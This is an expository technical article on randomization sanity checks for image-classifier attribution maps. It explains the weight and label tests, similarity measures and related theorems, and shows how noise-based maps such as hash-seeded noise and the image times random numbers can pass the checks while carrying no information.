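# Random and Trivial Attributions That Pass Randomization Sanity Checks

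## The two randomization tests and what a pass shows

An attribution method is a procedure for explaining a single decision of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input for its importance to the output. In a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and software displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. Researchers call this an attribution map or a saliency map. Engineers use these maps to look for faults in a model, such as telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and a doctor might want one before trusting a model's diagnosis.

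It is hard to tell whether an attribution map is right because there is no independent record of which pixels the network relied on. For years, researchers judged maps largely by eye. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the danger as confirmation bias. Viewers compare the map with the object's location in the image, without checking it against the model.

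*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of attribution methods that don't require a known correct map. Each test randomizes something the map ought to depend on and checks whether the map changes. One replaces the weights the model learned in training with random numbers. The other retrains the model on shuffled labels. Part of the motive was that maps from some popular attribution methods looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model.

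### How the maps are computed

The methods in question explain image classifiers. A classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and computes a raw score called a logit for each class it knows; a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Write S(x) for the logit of one chosen class. Three of the methods then fit on a line each:

- Gradient: ∂S/∂x
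- Gradient × input: x ⊙ ∂S/∂x
- Integrated gradients: (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The gradient measures how fast the logit would rise or fall if one pixel changed slightly. Gradient × input multiplies that rate by the pixel's value (⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication). Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, to the real image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images.

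The plain gradient can be small even when a feature matters, and the averaging in integrated gradients deals with this weakness. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates it with f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the curve has flattened by x = 1, where the gradient is only about 0.034. Integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993.

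Five other methods matter here. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backward through the network but sets negative gradient values to zero at every ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backward through the network. Each node receives a share of the score and divides it among the nodes below, until every pixel has a share (Gupta and Arora, 2019, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*). Grad-CAM uses the coarse feature maps at the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting coarse map by the guided backpropagation map to get pixel-level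 detail.

These families overlap. In ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added at each unit), ε-LRP, a version of LRP, gives the same map as gradient × input. So does a version of DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with a reference value, if the reference input is zero.

### A map that ought to change

Adebayo and colleagues motivate the weight test with about the smallest model there is:

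f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient of this function is (w₁, w₂), so the gradient map is just the weights. Suppose training gave w = (3, −1) and the input is x = (2, 1). The gradient map is then (3, −1), and gradient × input gives (6, −1), whose scores add up to the output, 5. If we replace the weights with random ones, say (−0.5, 2), the gradient map becomes (−0.5, 2) and gradient × input becomes (−1, 2). Both maps change to show that the second feature now affects the output more than the first. A rule that computes its scores from x alone, as an edge detector does, would return the same map for both sets of weights, so it does not measure how this model uses its input.

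### Randomizing the weights

The weight randomization test applies the same comparison to real networks. We first compute the attribution map of an image on the trained network. We then re-initialize some of the weights, replacing their trained values with new random ones, compute the map of the same image again, and measure how similar the two maps are.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started at the output layer and worked down to the input, keeping each layer random as they moved to the next, until no learned weights remained. In the second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, which isolates how much a map depends on that layer.

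The largest model in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers randomized its weights block by block in 17 steps. They also used two small networks, a convolutional one and a plain multi-layer one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

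### Shuffling the labels

The label randomization test randomizes the training labels instead of the network's weights. The experimenter shuffles the labels, so that a picture of a 0 may be labeled 7 and the next 0 labeled 3, and trains a new network of the same architecture on them. The experimenter then computes maps for the same test images on this network and on the one trained with true labels, and compares the maps. Shuffled labels follow no rule, but a large enough network can still memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, training each network until it got more than 95% of its shuffled training labels right. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing.

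In their medical example, someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and retrains the model. If the new map is the same as the original, the original explained nothing about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

### Measuring the change

Both tests need a measure of similarity, and Adebayo and colleagues used four. Two are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels: 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, −1 the reverse order. One version keeps the plus and minus signs of the scores and the other compares absolute scores, by size alone. The third measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. For a patch in maps A and B, with means μ, variances σ², covariance σ_AB and small constants C₁ and C₂, it is

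SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Identical patches score 1. The fourth measure summarizes the direction of local edges in each map as a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) and correlates the two summaries. To calibrate the measures, the researchers also scored maps against random masks, and the scores were near zero on nearly every measure. They set no numerical cut-off for a pass, so in practice a method passes when its two maps differ enough on the experimenter's chosen measure.

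The choice of similarity measure can decide whether an attribution method passes. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on an image model with a built-in attribution map, compares the map before and after full randomization. The cosine similarity is 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches in the two maps is 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation is negative. The overlap is the better guide here because cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative scores. Papers still use different measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes a game-theoretic attribution method, reports absolute Spearman and HOG scores and deliberately leaves out SSIM.

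### Which methods passed

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier workshop paper by four of the full study's six researchers, found that networks with random weights gave maps visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. The full study drew finer distinctions between the methods.

Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed in the weight test on any architecture or dataset. In one demonstration, replacing all the weights of a network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays left the guided backpropagation maps practically indistinguishable from the originals. In the label test, the guided backpropagation map did change, but it still had positive scores across most of the digit. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests.

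Gradient × input and integrated gradients had mixed results. After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, their maps still showed the outline of the bird in the test photograph, and the absolute Spearman, SSIM and HOG scores stayed high. But the signed Spearman correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Writers disagree about whether signs should count, and later accounts have recorded these two methods' results quite differently.

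| Method | Adebayo and colleagues | Mucsányi and colleagues | Sarpong and Commey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | pass | pass | pass |
| SmoothGrad | map changes substantially | pass | pass |
| Grad-CAM | pass | pass | partial |
| Gradient × input | mixed | unconvincing | pass |
| Integrated gradients | mixed | unconvincing | pass |
| Guided backpropagation | fail | fail | fail |

The strict reading appears in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), which counts only two methods as having fully passed. Results for LRP also conflict. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) extended the weight test to other methods that alter the backward pass and found that only DeepLIFT passed, while LRP failed with the rest. Sarpong and Commey, however, list ε-LRP as passing. The results differ partly because LRP is a family of rules, and ε-LRP is the one closest to gradient × input. Readers therefore learn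 little from a claim that a method "passes the sanity checks" unless they also know the variant, the similarity measure and the treatment of signs.

### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

Both tests rely on the idea that a faithful method should give different maps for two models that decide in different ways. A map is faithful if its high-scoring features are the ones the model's output depends on, and models that decide in different ways depend on different features. If the maps stay the same, the method is not faithful to at least one of the models, so a change in the map is a necessary condition for faithfulness.

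*When Explanations Lie* gives the example of a classifier's last layer, which turns shared features into separate scores for each class. A method whose map does not depend on that layer cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

Even a failure needs careful interpretation. It shows that the map does not depend on the learned weights, but the map may still reflect the architecture, which stays fixed throughout. The two models must also differ in what they respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and then similar maps reveal nothing about the method. When they trained a network to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing, guided backpropagation gave a map clearly different from the random network's.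 They accept that a method must depend on the model, but argue that this condition may be too weak to separate the methods in use, since both the gradient and guided backpropagation met it on their tasks.

A pass shows only that the map changed. Concluding that the map is faithful treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one, as two methods applied to the two-weight model show. The first method returns the weights in the wrong order, (w₂, w₁), which gives (−1, 3) with the trained weights and (2, −0.5) with the random ones. Its map changes as much as the gradient does, but both times it assigns each feature the other's weight. The second method gives both features the same score, w₁ + w₂, so it returns (2, 2) and then (1.5, 1.5). Its map also changes with the weights, but it contains no information about which feature the output depends on.

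Adebayo and colleagues did not claim that passing the tests shows an explanation is good. They concluded that invariances give "a concrete way to rule out the adequacy of the method for certain tasks", and they hoped the work would be a stepping stone towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". In the reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, one reviewer wrote that the criterion "can't identify really good explanations, only bad ones". The same reviewer suggested making the approach a named metric that other papers could cite and optimize for, but doubted that optimizing for it would advance the field much. Another reviewer called the tests a necessary condition and questioned the shuffled-label test, because the features that help a network classify an image may be the same ones that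 help it memorize the image. If so, a faithful map could stay the same when the network is trained on shuffled labels, and so fail the test.

This interpretation also appears in later surveys. Mucsányi and colleagues call the weight test a bare minimum requirement, and Sarpong and Commey write that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

Experiments by some of the original researchers support that last point. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether attribution maps help find mislabelled training examples. They flipped 10% of the labels in a birds-versus-dogs dataset, then compared a training image's map from a network trained with its correct label to the map from a network trained with the wrong one. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tried, including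 the plain gradient. This shows that a method can react to random weights and still be of little help in finding a wrong label. The maps could still be faithful, since both networks may well have used the same pixels to reach different answers.

### What a counterexample needs

To show that passing does not imply faithfulness, one needs a map that passes but carries no information about which input features the model's decision depends on. Passing requires a change that the similarity measure in use can detect. The equal-scores map above would be a problem under rank correlation, which is undefined when all the scores are tied.

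Emptiness is the harder of the two to establish. The cleanest way is to construct a map without using the part of the model that makes the decision. A poor result on some other test is weaker evidence, because the other tests have their own flaws. Deletion tests, for example, remove the high-scored pixels and measure how far the output falls, but the output may fall only because an image with missing pixels is unlike anything the model saw in training.

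The swapped map (w₂, w₁) meets the first requirement but not the second. Although it is wrong, a reader who knew about the swap could undo it and recover the true scores, which is impossible with an empty map.

### Filter or ranking

Researchers use the tests in two ways, and a counterexample affects each differently. The first use is as a filter, which rules out a method if its map fails to change and keeps the rest for further examination. Adebayo and colleagues framed their study this way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) follows them and makes a suitably modest claim, taking the gradual decay of its maps under cascading randomization as support for dependence on learned parameters. *SUNY* (2023), which presents a method for explaining convolutional networks, goes further with the same filter, describing it as a way to validate whether a method can count as a reliable explanation of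 the model's behavior. It reports a pass based on an example image.

The second use is to rank methods by similarity and call the one with the lowest score best. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) re-initialized the last three layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and described the configuration of its own method with the lowest similarity as performing "best". The paper puts the word in quotation marks and acknowledges published criticism of the test, but it still interprets a lower score as stronger sensitivity to the learned weights.

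Unlike filtering out methods that fail, ranking those that pass requires the assumption that more change means a better map. The argument that a good method must pass does not support this assumption. It is also unclear whether a perfect map should change completely. Mucsányi and colleagues mention that a convolutional network with random weights and only a trained linear layer on top reaches about 4% accuracy on the thousand classes of ImageNet, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Random layers evidently keep some useful information about the image, so a faithful map of a partly random network might rightly look somewhat like the original. Because no one knows how much similarity is correct, a lower similarity score is not evidence of a better method.

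Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make this their main criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They agree that good methods should be sensitive to a model's parameters, but conclude that the tests are an inadequate criterion for ranking methods.

The field's terms do not consistently separate these uses. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, classifies the weight test under fidelity, a near-synonym for faithfulness. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), on explaining weather-forecasting models, runs both weight randomization and deletion tests, but uses "sensitivity" only for the former and "faithfulness" only for the latter. This convention is safer because it prevents a pass on the weight test from being reported as a faithfulness result.

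A randomization test can still serve as a filter if an empty map passes it, because a filter only needs to remove some of the bad methods. But passing the test can't then be treated as validation. The problem is worse when the test is used to rank methods, because an empty map will rank above a faithful one whenever it changes more under randomization.

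## Maps of pure random noise

The simplest empty map consists of random numbers. A method that returns one never runs the network, so its scores contain no information about which pixels the network used. Whether the method passes the randomization tests depends on when the software draws the numbers.

### Fixed, fresh and hash-seeded noise

Suppose an image has n pixels and a network has weights θ. There are at least three ways to fill the map with noise:

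- Fixed noise: draw n random scores once, store them, and return the same list for every network.
- Fresh noise: draw n new scores every time someone runs the method.
- Hash-seeded noise: compute a hash of θ, start the random-number generator from that hash, and draw n scores.

Fixed noise fails both tests because the trained network and the randomized one get the same scores, which makes SSIM and both rank correlations equal 1.

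Fresh noise passes both the weight-randomization and label-randomization tests because separate draws are independent. The map would change just as much if the experimenter left the weights and labels alone.

Hash-seeded noise is made by hashing the file of a network's weights and using the result as the seed for a random-number generator, which produces the map. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short number, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated number. A generator started from the same seed always produces the same sequence. The same network therefore always gets the same map, and a network with different weights gets a different one. This construction is worked out here and does not come from a published source.

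In the weight test, re-initializing the output layer alone changes the file, the hash and every score in the map. Under cascading randomization, the similarity therefore drops to about zero at the first step and stays there. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) says the original test treats a faster drop in similarity as a sign of a more faithful method. By that standard, hash-seeded noise gets a nearly ideal curve.

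It also passes the label test. A network trained on shuffled labels ends up with different weights from one trained on true labels, so it has a different hash. With a 64-bit seed, two different networks have about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of sharing a seed.

Hash-seeded noise depends on the weights, but only as a string of bytes. Consider a model that ignores its third input:

f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃

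Across many networks of this form, with slightly different values for the first two weights, hash-seeded noise gives x₁ and x₃ the highest score about a third of the time each. Unlike the swapped map of the previous section, these scores cannot be rearranged to recover the weights. At most, someone with a list of candidate networks could use the map to identify the right one, by hashing each candidate and finding the match. Anything they then learned about its decisions would come from studying the network itself.

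### How close to zero the similarity falls

The expected rank correlation of two independent maps is 0, and a short calculation gives the size of chance deviations from 0. The Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation of the two lists of ranks. If a and b are these lists, each shifted and scaled so that its entries sum to 0 and their squares sum to 1, then the correlation is r = Σ aᵢbᵢ.

If the maps are independent, every pairing of the entries of a with those of b is equally likely. Each bᵢ then averages 0, and so does r. The average of bᵢ² is 1/n, and the average of bᵢbⱼ for two different pixels is −1/(n(n−1)), because the entries sum to 0. The products aᵢaⱼ over all pairs of different pixels sum to −1 for the same reason. Putting these together:

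Var(r) = 1/n + 1/(n(n−1)) = 1/(n−1)

The standard deviation is therefore 1/√(n−1). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels, so the standard deviation is about 0.0045. A correlation of just 0.05 would be 11 standard deviations from zero. For an MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the standard deviation is 0.036, so the correlation would still be far too small for the two maps to look related.

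Noise passes less reliably when the input is small. With ten features, as in a small table of patient data, the correlation between two noise maps has a standard deviation of 0.33, so a single pair can agree well by chance. Including the input in the hashed data gives each input its own noise, and averaging over 100 inputs then reduces the standard deviation to 0.033.

On a linear model, the weight test can fail to distinguish the gradient from noise. The model's gradient map is its list of weights, which re-initialization makes random, and Adebayo and colleagues note that gradients on a random linear model look like white noise. If the new weights are independent draws from one distribution, their rank correlation with the trained weights has exactly the same distribution as the rank correlation between two noise maps. Repeating the test would therefore never separate the gradient from hash-seeded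 noise by this score, even though the gradient correctly describes both the trained and re-initialized models and the noise describes neither.

To calibrate the similarity measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared random masks with each other and with real attribution maps of 50 images from the ImageNet validation set, and the noise scored low. They used an SSIM window 5 pixels wide and rescaled the Gaussian masks to lie between −1 and 1.

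| Maps compared | Signed Spearman | Absolute Spearman | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian masks | 0.00018 | 0.00043 | −0.0013 | 0.00023 |
| Two uniform masks | 0.00016 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.00076 |
| Gradient and Gaussian mask | −0.00049 | 0.00032 | −0.0016 | 0.00027 |
| Integrated gradients and Gaussian mask | 0.00084 | 0.00059 | 0.0048 | 0.00018 |
| Gradient × input and Gaussian mask | 0.00081 | 0.00099 | −0.0024 | 0.00023 |

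These numbers agree with the calculation. At 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size of Inception v3, the rank correlation between two independent maps has a standard deviation of 0.0033, and every rank correlation in the table is smaller than that. The only value noticeably above zero is the HOG score of two uniform masks.

The calibration tested whether a high similarity score is meaningful, and it is, because chance alone does not produce one. But a method that outputs fresh noise each time would get the scores in the first two rows on the weight test, since it would supply just such a pair of masks. A low score can therefore occur even when a method does not depend on the model at all.

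### Why noise gives the lowest SSIM

Binder and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about SSIM, which is a product of two factors:

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Their Theorem 1 concerns maps with given patch means whose expected covariance is not negative, σ_AB ≥ 0. Among these, a random map with zero covariance has the lowest absolute SSIM, and that lowest value is at most C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). The proof holds the variances fixed as well as the means, and it takes four steps:

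1. The first factor contains only the means and C₁, so changing the covariance leaves it alone.
2. In the second factor, the denominator is constant and positive. The numerator is 2σ_AB + C₂, which cannot be negative when σ_AB ≥ 0, and it is smallest when σ_AB = 0.
3. The second factor is then C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).
4. The square (|μ_A| − |μ_B|)² is never negative, so 2|μ_Aμ_B| ≤ μ_A² + μ_B². The first factor is therefore at most 1 in size, and the product is no larger than the value in step 3.

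To put a number on the bound, take noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, which has variance 1/12, or about 0.083. The usual choice of constant is C₂ = (0.03L)², where L is the range of the scores, so here C₂ = 0.0009. The bound is

0.0009 / (0.0833 + 0.0833 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.0054

Two maps with the same means and variances but a correlation of 0.5 would score about 0.50. Noise centred on zero scores even lower, because the first factor also averages almost zero. This is why the calibration's uniform masks, which ranged from −1 to 1, scored only 0.00076.

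The condition on the covariance matters little in practice. Without it, a pair of maps with a very slightly negative covariance of −C₂/2 would make the numerator exactly zero, and so could score lower than independent noise. But C₂ is so small that the difference is negligible, and Binder and colleagues point out that independent noise reaches very small values whether or not the condition holds.

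The theorem also concerns expected covariance, whereas software computes SSIM from the covariance measured in each window. In a window of 5 by 5 pixels, the covariance of two noise maps typically differs from zero by about a fifth of the noise variance. These deviations are positive as often as negative, so they cancel in the average over the whole map.

### Rank correlation and squared error

The same problem arises with the Spearman correlation, which Binder and colleagues cover in their Theorem 3. This measure is the covariance of the ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the covariance is not negative, the lowest possible correlation is 0, which independent noise reaches on average.

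They add that, for ordinary ranks, this condition holds exactly when the covariance of the scores is not negative, but that is not true in general. For example, if six pixels have the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in one map and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 100 in the other, the last pixel makes the covariance of the scores positive, but the rank correlation is −0.14. This error does not affect Theorem 3, because the theorem places its condition directly on the ranks.

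Theorem 4 concerns the mean squared error, where a larger value means a bigger change. Different methods produce scores on different scales, so Binder and colleagues first divide each map by its root mean square, which makes the average squared score 1. The expected squared difference between the two maps is then

D = 1 + 1 − 2(σ_AB + μ_Aμ_B) / √(E[A²]E[B²])

When the covariance σ_AB is not negative, D is largest at σ_AB = 0. If the scores also average zero, the maximum is 2, and independent noise reaches it. Independent uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, so D is only 2 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5. A noise map therefore needs some negative scores to reach the maximum.

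The division matters because the raw squared error grows with the variance of the maps, so multiplying every noise score by 10 would make the error 100 times as large. Dividing by the maximum score would work poorly, since the largest of many random draws varies from map to map and grows with the number of pixels. Binder and colleagues also preferred the root mean square to the standard deviation because it measures distance from zero, and in most of these methods a score of zero means the pixel contributed nothing.

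### Adding noise to a good map

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomizing the model from the amount of noise in the attribution method. This problem affects methods that are only partly noise, including real gradients. In the conference version of their paper, they warn that using the randomization score to tune a method's settings may lead to choosing a noisier method.

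Adding noise to a faithful method's maps can improve its score on a randomization check. Suppose the maps before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.4 because the partly random network still responds to some of the same pixels. If we add independent noise with k times the map's variance to each map, the covariance stays the same and each variance grows by a factor of 1 + k, so the correlation falls to 0.4 / (1 + k). The correlation between a noisy map and its clean version falls to 1 / √(1 + k).

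| Noise variance k | Similarity after randomization | Agreement with the clean map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The method in the last row has the best randomization score, and the method in the first row has the worst. An experimenter relying only on this score would have no reason to stop adding noise.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects the map. That addresses the ranking in this table, but pure noise still passes. For fresh noise, the result is wrong because the map would have changed without randomization. Hash-seeded noise does change because of the new weights, so its result is correct, but the map is still uninformative.

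### Noise as a baseline

Researchers who use noise as a baseline have already run into this problem. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, compared attribution methods on networks that predict the decade of a global temperature map. They scored each method by its improvement over a random map, which was meant to do badly on every measure. For most measures, the software drew a new random map whenever a test required another explanation. For the randomization measures, Bommer and colleagues held the random map fixed to imitate a method whose output stays the same when the network changes.

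They had good reason to make the exception. Their improvement score for randomization is 1 − q/q₀, where q is the average correlation between a method's maps before and after randomization, and q₀ is the same average for the baseline. A fixed map has q₀ = 1, so a method with q = 0.3 scores 0.7. Fresh noise would have q₀ close to zero. On their grid of 144 by 95 points, a typical chance correlation between two maps is about 0.0085. With a q₀ of that size, the same method would score roughly −34 if q₀ were positive and +36 if it were negative.

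### Running the method twice

If an experimenter runs a fresh-noise method twice on the same trained network, the two maps are unrelated, so the change under randomization no longer looks impressive. Adebayo and colleagues based their tests on the statistical idea of comparing a natural experiment with an artificially randomized one. Such a comparison benefits from a control in which nothing changes, and a repeat run provides one with little extra computation.

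The repeat must compute the map again. Plots of cascading randomization usually begin with the unrandomized network, where the similarity is 1. If the software gets that first point by comparing a stored map with itself, the point is 1 for every method, including one that returns fresh noise.

Some useful methods also involve chance. SmoothGrad, for example, uses noisy copies of the image, so two runs on the same network give slightly different maps. A sensible control therefore allows for small differences and tests whether two runs on the trained network are more similar to each other than a run on the trained network is to a run on the randomized one. Fresh noise fails this test because the similarity is about zero in both comparisons.

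Programmers can hide the weakness by accident. Many set the random seed once at the top of a script so that others can reproduce their results. Successive calls within the script still draw different noise, so the method passes the weight test, and rerunning the script reproduces the pass with the same figures. If the programmer instead resets the seed before each call, the method returns the same noise each time and fails, so the result depends on where the seed is set.

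Hash-seeded noise gets through the control in any case. Two runs on one network give identical maps, as they would for the plain gradient. The expected rank correlations of the three methods are:

| Map | Trained and random weights | True and shuffled labels | Two runs on one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hash-seeded noise | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A stricter test is to train the same network twice on the true labels, starting from different random weights, and compare the maps. The two networks would have similar accuracy, but hash-seeded noise would give them unrelated maps. Real methods also give different maps in this situation. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand found in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) that the gradients of image classifiers vary considerably with the randomness of training. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, integrated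 gradients and SmoothGrad could also attribute the decision to qualitatively different parts of the image. Some of that variation may be correct, since two networks can reach the same answer from different pixels. Total disagreement between retrained copies would be suspicious, but there is no agreed level of similarity that a good method should reach.

A cleaner control changes the weights without changing what the network computes. One can, for example, swap two hidden units along with all their connections. The output and gradient stay the same for every image, but the weights file changes, so hash-seeded noise produces a new map. *Unifying VXAI* describes a shift-invariance test based on the same principle, that any change in the map is unwanted when the model's behavior stays the same by design.

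This control detects hash-seeded noise as defined above, but a designer can evade it by hashing the network's logits on a fixed set of images, rounded to a few digits, instead of its weights. Swapping hidden units then leaves the hash and the map unchanged, while random weights and shuffled labels still change both. The scores are still noise, but to show this, an experimenter has to compare individual scores with how the output changes when the corresponding pixels change, which neither randomization test does.

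## The input image multiplied by random numbers

Pure noise looks like static, so anyone who sees the map is likely to distrust it. Multiplying the noise by the image removes that warning. Let x be the image and u a list of random numbers, one per pixel, drawn from a distribution centred on zero. The map is

E(x) = x ⊙ u

Where the image is black, x is 0, so the score is 0 too. Bright pixels tend to get large scores, positive or negative. If software ignores the sign when it displays the scores, the result is a grainy copy of the image.

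None of this comes from the model's computation. As with pure noise, a designer can seed u with a hash of the weights.

The factor x helps a reader guess which pixels contributed most. In a linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, pixel i contributes wᵢxᵢ, so a black pixel contributes nothing and a bright one tends to contribute more. But this is true of every linear model, and the reader can already see which pixels are bright in the photograph. The map adds no information about this model's weights.

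### Why real methods take this form

Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers to understand why the bird stayed visible in their gradient × input maps. For each ImageNet image x, they drew two random vectors u and v and measured the similarity of x ⊙ u and x ⊙ v. They used both truncated normal and uniform random numbers. The input dominated the product even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods close to gradient × input could mostly be returning the input when the gradient looks noisy, as it often does.

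The linear model shows the connection exactly. Its gradient is w, so gradient × input is x ⊙ w, and if we replace w with random numbers, the map becomes x ⊙ u. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same result, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as a noisy version of the input image. (Their derivation has an extra factor of 1/2, which doesn't affect any correlation.)

Re-initializing the output layer of a deep network already makes the gradient's sign random, even though the gradient isn't simply a list of weights. The logit is S = Σₖ aₖhₖ(x) + b, where the hₖ are the activations below the output layer and the aₖ are its new weights, so the gradient is Σₖ aₖ ∂hₖ/∂x. If the new weights come from a distribution symmetric about zero, the draws a and −a are equally likely, and replacing a with −a reverses the sign of every score. For each draw that gives a signed rank correlation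 of r with the original map, an equally likely draw gives −r, so the average correlation over draws is exactly zero.

This applies to the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, and it helps explain why their signed correlations fall to zero almost as soon as randomization begins. But an average of zero can mean little. If a method returned the image multiplied by +1 or −1 according to a hash of the weights, its signed correlation would also average zero over many random networks, even though each individual correlation would be either 1 or −1. Reporting the spread of the correlations as well as their average would expose this method, but not x ⊙ u.

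### Signed and absolute scores

A picture of four pixels is enough to show that the result depends on the measure. Take x = (10, 8, 1, 0), u = (0.5, −1.2, 0.9, −0.3) and v = (0.8, 0.6, −1.1, 0.4). The two maps are

x ⊙ u = (5, −9.6, 0.9, 0)
x ⊙ v = (8, 4.8, −1.1, 0)

The Spearman correlation between the two maps is 0.2 with signs kept. It rises to 0.8 with absolute values, because the two bright pixels then rank above the two dark ones in both maps.

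For a large image, we can calculate the ordinary correlation. Let u and v be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of |u| is √(2/π), about 0.80. Let m be the average of |x| over the pixels and s the average of x².

With signs kept, each map averages 0. The average of their product is s times the average of u times the average of v, which is also 0, so the signed maps are uncorrelated and x ⊙ u passes. This requires u to average 0. If u, v and the pixel values were all spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation would be 0.43.

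The absolute maps are |x||u| and |x||v|, which share the factor |x|:

1. Each map averages m√(2/π).
2. Their product averages (2/π)s.
3. The covariance is the second quantity minus the square of the first, or (2/π)(s − m²).
4. Each map's square averages s, so its variance is s − (2/π)m².

The correlation is therefore

r = (2/π)(s − m²) / (s − (2/π)m²)

For pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, m = 1/2 and s = 1/3, so r = 0.053/0.174, or about 0.30. For a uniformly grey image, s = m² and the correlation is zero, because the brightness doesn't vary. The more the brightness varies relative to its average, the higher the correlation, up to a limit of 2/π, or about 0.64.

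### Black pixels on MNIST

Rank correlation can go much higher than this limit when an image has many black pixels. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) pointed this out in *A Note About*, a reply to Adebayo and colleagues' workshop paper, which had reported that attribution maps barely change when a network's weights are randomized. Their example was integrated gradients on MNIST, where nearly 80% of a typical image is black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero on any network. Two maps of the same digit therefore agree on most pixels, whichever networks produced them.

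To measure the effect, Sundararajan and Taly generated pairs of random positive vectors with 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image, and set the same entries to zero in both. When half the entries were zero, the rank correlation between the vectors was already above 0.8.

A short calculation gives the same result. Let p be the share of pixels that are zero in both maps, and let the remaining scores be positive and independent. Put the ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. The zeros tie at p/2, and the other pixels spread evenly from p to 1. The covariance of the ranks comes only from the split between zero and non-zero pixels and equals p(1 − p)/4. The variance also includes the spread among the non-zero pixels, which adds (1 − p)³/12. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

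r = 3p / (1 + p + p²)

The correlation is 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8, although the non-zero scores are unrelated. The second figure matches the correlation of nearly 1.0 that the workshop paper found on MNIST. The shared zeros probably also explain why, in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), cascading randomization of a convolutional network trained on MNIST lowered the correlations only slightly for integrated gradients and gradient × input.

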